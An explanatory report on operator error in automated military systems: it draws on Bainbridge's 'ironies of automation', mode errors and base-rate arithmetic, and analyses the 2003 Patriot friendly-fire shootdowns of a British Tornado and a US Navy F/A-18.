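# Operator error and unexpected failures in military AI as autonomy increases

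## How automation changes the operator's work and errors

Armed forces increasingly use automation, meaning that machines do sensing, deciding or acting that people used to do. Missile defences classify aircraft and can fire on them, drones fly long stretches of their missions by autopilot, and software recommends targets to the officers who approve strikes. A person usually still sets the machine up, watches it, judges when to trust it and steps in when it fails. That person can make mistakes that the crew of a simpler weapon had little chance to make.

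Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, had described such mistakes for decades, mostly in industrial plants and cockpits. In 2016, Robert Hoffman, Timothy Cullen and John Hawley wrote about the military case in "The myths and costs of autonomous weapon systems", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In companion articles from 2013, 2014 and 2018, Hoffman and other colleagues developed the claim that automation gives operators new work and new ways to go wrong, and that an army that automates to save on people and training will be poorly prepared to cope.

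### One engagement under different kinds of control

Suppose a missile battery guarding an airfield detects an object on radar 40 kilometres away. The battery's computer opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, course and presumed identity. A person or the computer must then decide what the object is, whether it is hostile, whether to fire, and whether to let the missile continue after launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes these steps for the Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system that Hawley knew from more than 35 years' work as an engineering psychologist.

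Under manual control, people do most or all of this. With a person in the loop, the machine may do much of the work, but the system cannot complete the action until that person decides. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, for example, the computer detects and classifies, the crew brings in outside information, and the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. Under supervisory control, or "on the loop", the operator sets goals, watches the machine work and intervenes when needed. In Patriot's automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it.

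Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does not act, a system in semi-automatic mode holds fire and the aircraft flies on, whether it is friendly or hostile, but a system in automatic mode launches the missile.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without human guidance once someone has started it. Hawley uses the word only for systems in which people can no longer intervene, and calls a loosely supervised system "near-autonomous". Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that the word obscures the difference between self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Switching the battery to automatic increases its self-directedness but not its self-sufficiency,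 because its ability to classify aircraft stays the same.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object to ranking whole systems on a single scale of autonomy, because a mission consists of many simultaneous functions, and each can divide the work between person and machine differently. In the battery, the computer may classify the object alone while a person keeps the decision to fire. That person is in the loop for firing but relies on the computer's classification, so an operator's authorisation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when the classification is wrong.

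US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Advocates of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", but *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* objects that people interpret the phrase in widely varying ways. It could cover a person who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away or one who watches it until impact and can call it off, and the psychology of error is quite different in these two jobs.

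### The tasks left to the crew

When a machine takes over a task from a person, the rest of the person's job changes too. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws mainly on process plants, explains why. A designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody selected these tasks because people would do them well, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. Hawley calls them "residual functions"; this report calls them "residual tasks".

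At the battery, the tasks left to the crew start before any aircraft appears. The crew chooses the operating mode, marks out the area to defend and the corridors for friendly traffic, and loads the codes for IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically). If an operator enters last week's corridor, every later step can run as designed and the battery can still fire at a friendly aircraft. A crew working by hand might catch the mistake when deciding whether to fire, because someone wonders why a hostile pilot would fly calmly along a transit route. When the machine applies the entry, hours can pass between the mistake and its effect, and the person on duty by then may not be the one who made it.

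Designers also do a kind of set-up, years earlier, when they write their assumptions into the software. Bainbridge counted designers' errors as a major source of operating trouble, and remarked that people who had collected data on them were reluctant to publish. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) reports that in 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications to a software malfunction when they crossed the international date line. A machine's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not foresee is usually called brittleness. Air defence has many such situations. Hawley describes engagement algorithms as working in black and white, which leaves ambiguous cases to the operators, if they have the time and expertise.

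Having two modes also allows mode errors, which are actions that would be right in one operating mode but are wrong in the current one. For example, an operator might see a doubtful track and leave the controls alone while she asks headquarters about it. This is prudent in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode she has in effect consented to the shot. Confusion of this general kind contributed to one of the two incidents in which Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Bradshaw and colleagues list the growth of features, options and modes among the drawbacks of supposedly flexible automation, since each addition creates new ways to fail.

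The crew then has to wait and watch for rare events, and people are poor at sustaining this kind of attention, called vigilance, over long periods. Bainbridge, relying on studies by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, put the limit at about half an hour for even a highly motivated person watching a display on which very little happens. An air-defence shift lasts many times that. Hawley adds that automation can make monitoring harder because operators have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to follow, since the system has more components.

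Logs and alarms do not ensure that operators notice faults. Requiring operators to keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the display shows no trend until the fault is beyond control.

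If the operator does look up in time and sees that the computer has labelled the object hostile, she has to judge whether to believe it. Bainbridge thought that this task, taken literally, was impossible. The computer is used because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check its reasoning in real time. She can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. And if the designers added the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

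Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Hawley writes that long periods of successful operation lead to over-trust, in which crews become complacent and stop making checks they would otherwise make. Psychologists use the related term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag, and experimenters have since measured it in military tasks. Under-trust can leave a crew insisting on examining every engagement. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, that crew could be overwhelmed while the missiles get through. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She also cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves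 and had to check the computer as well.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave these tendencies their standard names, misuse and disuse, in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation more than it deserves, and disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped. A general instruction to trust the machine less is a poor remedy because reducing misuse tends to increase disuse. A crew that overrides the machine more readily will spare some friendly aircraft but also let some missiles in. The crew's trust needs to vary with the situation, and Bradshaw and colleagues' pair of properties helps describe how. Over-trust gives a machine more freedom than its competence in the present circumstances warrants, and under-reliance gives it less. NASA under-relied on early Mars rovers when, worried about the high cost of failure, it had a large team of engineers micromanage them even though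 they could have done more by themselves.

If the operator doubts the label, she needs situation awareness to overrule it, meaning a correct and current picture of what is happening and what will happen next. She may not have one. People who control a process by hand build that picture as they work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A military operator may have much less time, since an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards her at 250 metres a second, is overhead in under three minutes. Hawley reports considerable evidence that operators outside the control loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to act on it. The delay grows when equipment works competently but communicates little, which the cognitive engineer David Woods calls "strong silent automation".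 Bradshaw and colleagues treat such automation as a problem even where the machine's freedom matches its abilities, because the people around it cannot anticipate what it will do.

Even an operator with a full picture of the situation may have lost the skill to act on it, or never had it. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent a year monitoring may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less people use it, and they do not retain what they learn only in the classroom. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual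 and less workload.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge also worried that the plant depended on skills their successors would never acquire. The same could happen at the battery, where the first supervisors may have classified thousands of aircraft themselves on older equipment. A recruit who has only watched the computer do it has little experience to draw on when the computer is wrong, and the better the computer, the less practice the recruit gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

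### The argument of 2016

Hoffman, Cullen and Hawley argued that the human costs of autonomous weapon systems rose as the US Army and Air Force became more accustomed to them, when they should have fallen. Sinclaire (2016) summarized their argument this way in *New digital journal*, when announcing the issue of the *Bulletin* that carried their article.

Costs rose over time. If machines simply took over people's tasks, costs would have been high in the early years and then fallen as crews learned, so something is wrong with that idea. The companion articles offer an explanation. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) identifies three beliefs as myths: that automation reduces the need for manpower, that operators need less training, and that there will be fewer errors.

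1. When a machine takes over a function, people acquire new tasks. Hoffman and colleagues mention monitoring the technology and coordinating with it.
2. The new tasks demand skill. The 2018 article calls for operators trained to high proficiency, and Bradshaw and colleagues say that more autonomy takes different kinds of expertise and not always fewer people.
3. People do these tasks unreliably, for the reasons that Bainbridge and Hawley give, and the machine leaves the hardest cases to them.
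4. Enthusiasts, and some of the programmes that buy military technology, assume otherwise, and staff and train on that assumption.
5. So errors continue in new forms, and the savings in people and training that justified the purchase do not arrive.

The Patriot's history supports the premise about staffing, since the Army cut crew training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War while relying more on automation. Even in a well-run programme, costs would stay up because people use any improvement in a system to work at a new intensity and tempo, which Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems. If automation frees half of an operator's attention, a commander will be tempted to give that operator a second battery, which would leave the operator as busy as before.

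The claim that automation brings new kinds of error is well supported, but the case that it increases total errors is weaker, because new kinds of error can appear while the total falls. When Hoffman and colleagues write that the reality of automation "rarely matches its promise", they are comparing it with what was promised. Judging its safety requires a comparison with the same mission done by hand, including how often a manual crew would have shot at the wrong aircraft or missed an incoming missile. Rising costs don't show that errors have increased either, since costs may rise because forces use a weapon more often or for harder missions.

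Hawley does not oppose highly automated air defence. He writes that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to take part directly in the loop. Bainbridge argued more bluntly that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Neither asks for a return to manual control, but both object that organisations buy the machine and neglect the job it creates. The 2016 argument seems strongest when read the same way, as a claim about what armed forces should budget and prepare for.

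### What it means to expect an error

According to Hawley, human factors specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of error that a given design, training course and crew arrangement will produce, but very weak at predicting how many there will be and when. The word "expected" tends to blur this distinction. A specialist who inspects our battery could say with some confidence that a crew will one day accept a false hostile label in automatic mode, but not whether that will happen next week or in ten years.

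A little arithmetic shows why the prediction is still worth having. Suppose, purely for illustration, that crew and computer together reach the wrong answer in 1 out of every 1,000 engagement decisions. Any single decision is then right with probability 0.999. If the decisions are independent, the probability that 5,000 of them are all right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 1 − 0.007 = 0.993

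At an error rate of one in 1,000, there is a 99.3% chance of at least one error in 5,000 decisions. On average there will be five, though anything from one to nine would be unremarkable, and the calculation can't show which decisions will be wrong. A commander who has seen 500 good decisions in a row has learned rather little, since a run that long would occur about 61% of the time at this error rate.

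The same calculation shows how much supervision matters. If the computer alone is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and an alert operator catches nine in ten of its errors, the combined error rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of at least one error in 5,000 decisions falls to 39%. If the operator is tired or complacent and catches only half of the errors, that chance rises to 92%. Because the software is identical in both cases, testing the machine by itself gives a poor forecast of how the battery will perform.

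It is unrealistic to assume that errors are independent. One fault in the classification software affects every battery that runs it, and crews who took the same course tend to have the same gaps, so errors cluster. In the extreme case, where all 5,000 decisions are either right or wrong together, the chance of any error drops back to 1 in 1,000, but if it happens, there are 5,000 errors. A long clean record is therefore even less reassuring than the simple calculation suggests, because it may only mean that the conditions that trigger a shared fault have not yet occurred.

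Hawley ties his view to the sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow calls an accident "normal" when a system's own characteristics make it inevitable that several failures will eventually interact in an unexpected way, even if such accidents are rare. One of these characteristics is tight coupling, which *A Stable Nuclear Future* describes as one action directly causing another with little slack in time, visibility or opportunity for people to step in. Automatic mode tightens the coupling of our battery because it removes the pause between classification and launch in which an operator had to approve the launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future* notes that normal accidents occur in manual systems too.

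Specialists can foresee general kinds of operator error even if normal accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw. For example, a specialist can predict that a crew will trust a false track, but the particular chain of events that puts the track on the screen, such as radar interference at the same moment as a failed IFF reply, may surprise everyone. Planners can prepare for that kind of error without knowing which chain will lead to it.

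### "User error" as a diagnosis

Suppose the battery has shot down a friendly aircraft and, according to the log, the operator had several seconds to stop the missile but did not. An inquiry could fairly call this user error, if the term means an operator's action or omission that leads to an unwanted result, whether or not the design or training made it more likely. But the inquiry would be wrong to treat that label as an explanation and look no further.

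Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014), in *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, argue against blaming the operator. They report an Army Research Laboratory review that traced the apparent shortcomings of Patriot crews to decisions that concept developers, software engineers and writers of procedures had made years before. The crews had trusted the system, as they were trained to do. One test that follows from this, although they do not put it in these words, is whether another operator from the same course would probably do the same in the same engagement. If so, dismissing the first operator will not prevent the next accident.

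The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for what a technological system did, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the person absorbs the blame and the system is protected. Supervisory control seems very likely to produce this result because, as Bradshaw and colleagues observe, only people are held responsible for consequences. When a machine is given authority to act, responsibility therefore stays with the nearest person.

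A crumple zone is close to the reverse of the better-known worry about autonomous weapons, the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. In a crumple zone somebody is held responsible, but it may be the wrong person. Debate about whom to punish can also leave out how the system failed. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that the debate over the responsibility gap does not capture the full scope for accidents, including unanticipated failures that harm people.

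The idea of the crumple zone has a limit, because operators and commanders still make some bad choices. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), which deals with blame in teams of people and machines, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer's automated defences correctly assess an approaching aircraft as benign. The captain overrules them, believing the aircraft is adopting an attack profile, and fires on what turns out to be an allied fighter. The fact that a person chose to fire does not settle how much that person is to blame. If the captain had time to check and no good reason for doubt, it would be strange to blame the death on the design of the display. The captain's distrust would seem more reasonable if the system had wrongly assessed threats as benign all month.

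Much the same is true of people further from the console. An officer who orders automatic mode in airspace full of friendly traffic, or who certifies a crew knowing that its training was too short, has also made a choice, often with more time and information than the operator had. Extending the inquiry up the chain of command need not excuse anyone, because investigators can find both the captain and the procurement office culpable.

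## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. Two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were friendly fire, a rate that Hawley (2007) calls unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it develops equipment.) In 2004 the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how its air defence branch had reached the point where such accidents were almost inevitable. British and American investigators had examined the same events, so there is more evidence than usual about the system's errors, the crews' errors and the decisions other people had made long before.

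### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery consists of launchers, a radar and a control station on a truck. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery's computers calculate the altitude, speed and trajectory of the objects the radar tracks, distinguish aircraft from missiles, and estimate where a missile will land. The control station shows the result as an icon, so operators see a symbol for "ballistic missile" and have to call up the underlying measurements to check it.

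Two soldiers sit side by side at the screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had lived alongside a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes how one of them "hooks" a track with a joystick to start identifying it. Another display, called track amplification data, shows whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

The battery also sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. Coalition aircraft in Iraq could answer with an unencrypted code called Mode 1 or an encrypted one called Mode 4. The computer treats no reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

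The battery holds fire by default in semi-automatic mode and fires by default in automatic mode. In either mode, an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the major problem with automatic mode is that once a crew has selected it, people have few chances to influence how the computer conducts the engagement.

An officer called the tactical director coordinates several batteries from a battalion command post. The batteries in Iraq had two kinds of interceptor. The older PAC-2 explodes near its target, and the newer PAC-3 steers itself into the target.

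### Automatic mode before 2003

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. A person gave Safeguard permission to start, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley finds this reasonable for a system that would have intercepted the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There is little friendly traffic at that height, and people would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace where a computer can easily misclassify objects.

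The Army seems to have understood this at first. When it fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode, and Hawley's early studies had supported that caution. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and because a mostly automatic defence might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view. Upgrades from 1988 onwards had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, such as the Scuds Iraq was firing. Semi-automatic mode gave crews too little help against Scuds, so they switched to automatic. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had shot down no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review.

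One of the failures was caused by a software fault, not by the crew's inattention. The fault made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. *Patriot Missile Defense*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that a battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud approached, and was searching for the missile in the wrong place. Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data that showed some loss of accuracy after only eight hours.

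There were also anecdotal reports of batteries in automatic mode nearly firing on friendly aircraft. So the war gave the Army weaker grounds for trust than it believed at the time. Even if Patriot had intercepted every Scud, that would have been poor evidence that its computer could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. The Army nevertheless left the war confident in the system. By 2003 the culture of Patriot units emphasised, in a phrase Hawley quotes, "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

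In 1992 Hawley tried unsuccessfully to persuade the Army's system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode. He also wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published a version of it after the war in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). One of the lead technical specialists on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the 1992 draft "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

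Hawley is the only source for that compliment, and a general warning is easy to admire eleven years later. A series of the Army's own operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks, which is better evidence that the Army could have foreseen the accidents. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and crew training and operating procedures did not include information about it.

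### The Tornado, 22 March

Two Tornados were returning at night to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of the second aircraft.

1. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches again on the way back. The inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault all the same, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning.
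2. The pilot began to descend towards the base. The aircraft's flight profile now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which is a weapon that homes on radar transmissions.
3. A Patriot crew that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched in self-defence, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

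Patriot was not assigned to shoot at aircraft in this war. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, its role was to defend against ballistic missiles, and it was also permitted to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. When the computer labelled an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement therefore let the crew immediately attack a target they otherwise had no authority to attack.

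The IFF query added very little as a separate check on that label, because the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features for recognising hostile missiles. One broken transponder therefore helped to produce the wrong label and then appeared to confirm it.

The inquiry judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had put little effort into teaching them to recognise a false alarm.

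The battery's communications equipment was also still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The poor communications may also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, which the inquiry thought had made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on the fault in the aircraft, since a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT engineering thesis, adds that the voice relay was too slow for the crew to check the track with headquarters in the time they had.

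The ministry's account and the US investigation both found that the Patriot crew chose to fire on the Tornado, although the case is sometimes described as a machine firing because nobody stopped it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, quotes the US investigation's finding that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Leaving the decision to the crew did little to protect the Tornado because they had almost nothing to go on except the computer's classification.

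### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then remain in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. The arrangement gave them one, but it also meant that if a battery was in automatic mode and had a hostile track on its screen, an order to make a launcher ready was the same as an order to fire.

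Crews already had reason to doubt their screens. In February, Riggs was in a battalion command post in Kuwait when soldiers saw the symbol of an incoming Iraqi missile. A Raytheon employee yelled at them not to shoot, and the soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the symbols matched nothing in the sky. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce these false tracks, so crews could not practise on them. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

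Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor performance in 1991, told MIT Technology Review that batteries close to one another may have picked up each other's radar signals. The computers could then have generated false targets and matched them to real aircraft nearby.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the official summary. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The reports left everyone "increasingly confident that they were all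 detecting the same hostile missile".

The agreement between the two batteries justified much less confidence than it seemed to, because they were using the same kind of radar and computer and, if Postol is right, each may have been contributing to the other's mistake. The confidence would have been reasonable if their errors had been independent, since two systems that each err once in 1,000 cases would then both err only once in a million.

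The tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or did not remember under pressure, so the first available launcher fired two PAC-3 interceptors at a missile that did not exist. The F/A-18 was close enough for the interceptors' seekers to find it instead, and they killed its pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White.

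This is a clear example of a mode error, because the same order would have been a sensible precaution in semi-automatic mode. The standby procedure was supposed to add human control, but it made the error easier to commit because the last human decision before launch was now an order that sounded like a preparatory step.

Accounts differ on how the missile was launched and what the screens showed. The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch, while Hawley and Riggs's unnamed Army sources say that an order to bring the launchers up triggered an automatic launch. The official summary says operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley instead describes a false track caused by radar interference, and an aircraft that happened to be nearby. If Hawley is right, a better way of classifying aircraft would not have saved White, because the computer was classifying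 something that was not there. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, so the disagreement may be impossible to settle.

About 100 miles to the south, another crew avoided the same mistake that night. Their system reclassified the second F/A-18 from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data. They had more time because they were further to the rear. The next day, the crew that had shot down White's aircraft saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but no longer trusted the system enough to do so.

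### Machine, crew and organisation

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The computer classified a descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's IFF failed without warning its crew. | The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. |
| Crew | The operators fired on the computer's label without waiting to see whether it changed. | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode. Nobody aborted the interceptors. |
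| Organisation | Planners routed aircraft without regard to the batteries. The Army deployed a battery without its communications equipment and trained the crew to trust the system. | Units used standby as a makeshift safety catch. The Army did not pass on what it knew about false tracks. |

Some of the machine's errors resulted from decisions people had made earlier. The computer correctly applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles to the Tornado, but those criteria covered such missiles worldwide. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. McCarthy points out that battalion headquarters could have sent narrower criteria over the voice relay for the crew to enter by hand.

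Many training exercises before the war had also revealed the weakness of IFF. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" throughout the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Misidentification endangered Patriot crews too. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

The Army first attributed the crews' errors to a lack of vigilance. Hawley reports an email in which Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could sit through almost a full day of boredom and still be alert for a single minute of panic. These two accidents are not very good examples of that problem, because in both the operators noticed the track promptly. They went wrong in deciding what it was and what to do about it, so over-trust and missing information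 explain more than inattention does.

Hawley's laboratory attributed the failures mainly to the organisation. The Army taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by mastering routines, which its board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills". The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery's control station and the battalion command post. McCarthy examines the Tornado case level by level and finds failures at each one. For example, the air and land commands had liaison officers at each other's headquarters but still failed to coordinate the aircraft's approach with the position of the batteries.

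An Army board nevertheless recommended that the tactical director in the F/A-18 case receive a general officer's reprimand for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board had relied on hindsight in finding that the director had enough evidence to stop the missiles. The director also had very little time, since by Riggs's account the crew's screens showed the target destroyed within seconds. US Central Command, which ran the war, eventually announced that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

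Training is less convincing as a full explanation, because the officers who held their fire that night had presumably been trained the same way and still checked. But they also had more time, and the computer did not show them as the target.

### Why most alarms can be false

Part of the problem was arithmetic. Suppose that 4,000 friendly aircraft fly for every hostile missile, that the computer recognises every hostile missile, and that it mistakes 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 for one. The misclassification rate is purely illustrative. For each real missile, the crew then sees:

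- false alarms: 4,000 × 1/1,000 = 4
- true alarms: 1
- share of alarms that are false: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

The computer correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft, but four of every five alarms are false. A crew that hears "99.9% accurate" and concludes that a missile symbol is almost certainly a missile has confused the probability that a friendly aircraft is identified correctly with the probability that an alarm is real.

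The traffic ratio in the example is realistic. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, and gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1. Dividing the counts gives about 4,556 to 1, which would raise the share of false alarms in the example to 82%.

In the actual record, there were two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. Even at that low rate, two of the eleven engagements were friendly fire, because real missiles were so rare. The rate also understates how often the computer was wrong, since crews held fire on many false tracks. Sorties are a crude unit as well, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft many times. With about 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could be expected to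 kill someone.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air. If 100 missiles arrived in a large attack while 400 friendly aircraft were flying, the same misclassification rate would produce an average of 0.4 false alarms and 100 true ones. More than 99% of alarms would be real, so operators would have much more reason to trust the same computer.

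### The case for automatic mode

Automatic mode exists for saturation attacks, in which missiles arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol and operators who trusted it, but said these were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

Patriot also worked against the Iraqi missiles it was deployed to stop. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused coalition deaths or damage. This is much better evidence than the Army had in 1991, although the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. Commanders expected chemical warheads, and Army commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers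 at a camp in Kuwait.

With stakes like these, it can be right to fire even when most alarms are false. Suppose an alarm has only a 20% chance of being real, a mistaken shot kills two airmen, and there is no time to find out more. Firing then causes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 deaths on average. If a missile that gets through would kill *N* people, holding fire causes 0.2 × *N*, so firing saves lives on average whenever *N* is greater than eight. This leaves out a lot, such as the chance that the interceptor misses, but it shows why a high share of false alarms isn't enough to rule out automatic mode. The calculation changes if the crew can check, as the battery south of Karbala did. A few seconds spent checking a track's speed might prevent most mistaken shots with little added risk.

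In response to the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to request permission. The decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

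A single operating mode seems unlikely to suit every situation. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missile attacks and air defence at the same time, which is when choosing between automatic and semi-automatic mode is most difficult. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major system actions, fixing Mode 4, and improving the links between air defence systems.

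### What the Army changed

Some of the fixes were technical. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio that gave battalion command posts voice and data links to higher headquarters, and software that was better at identifying and classifying objects. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says it has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. When Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent to an engagement, so they don't have to rely on launcher readiness to control whether the system fires.

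The Army also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors encouraged trainees to question the computer's classification and showed them how to test it. Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right.

Training changed less than the equipment did. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases under expert instructors, and tried it with soldiers from an operational unit, with positive results. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. New controls such as Weapon Safe changed how crews used the system, so operators had more to learn.

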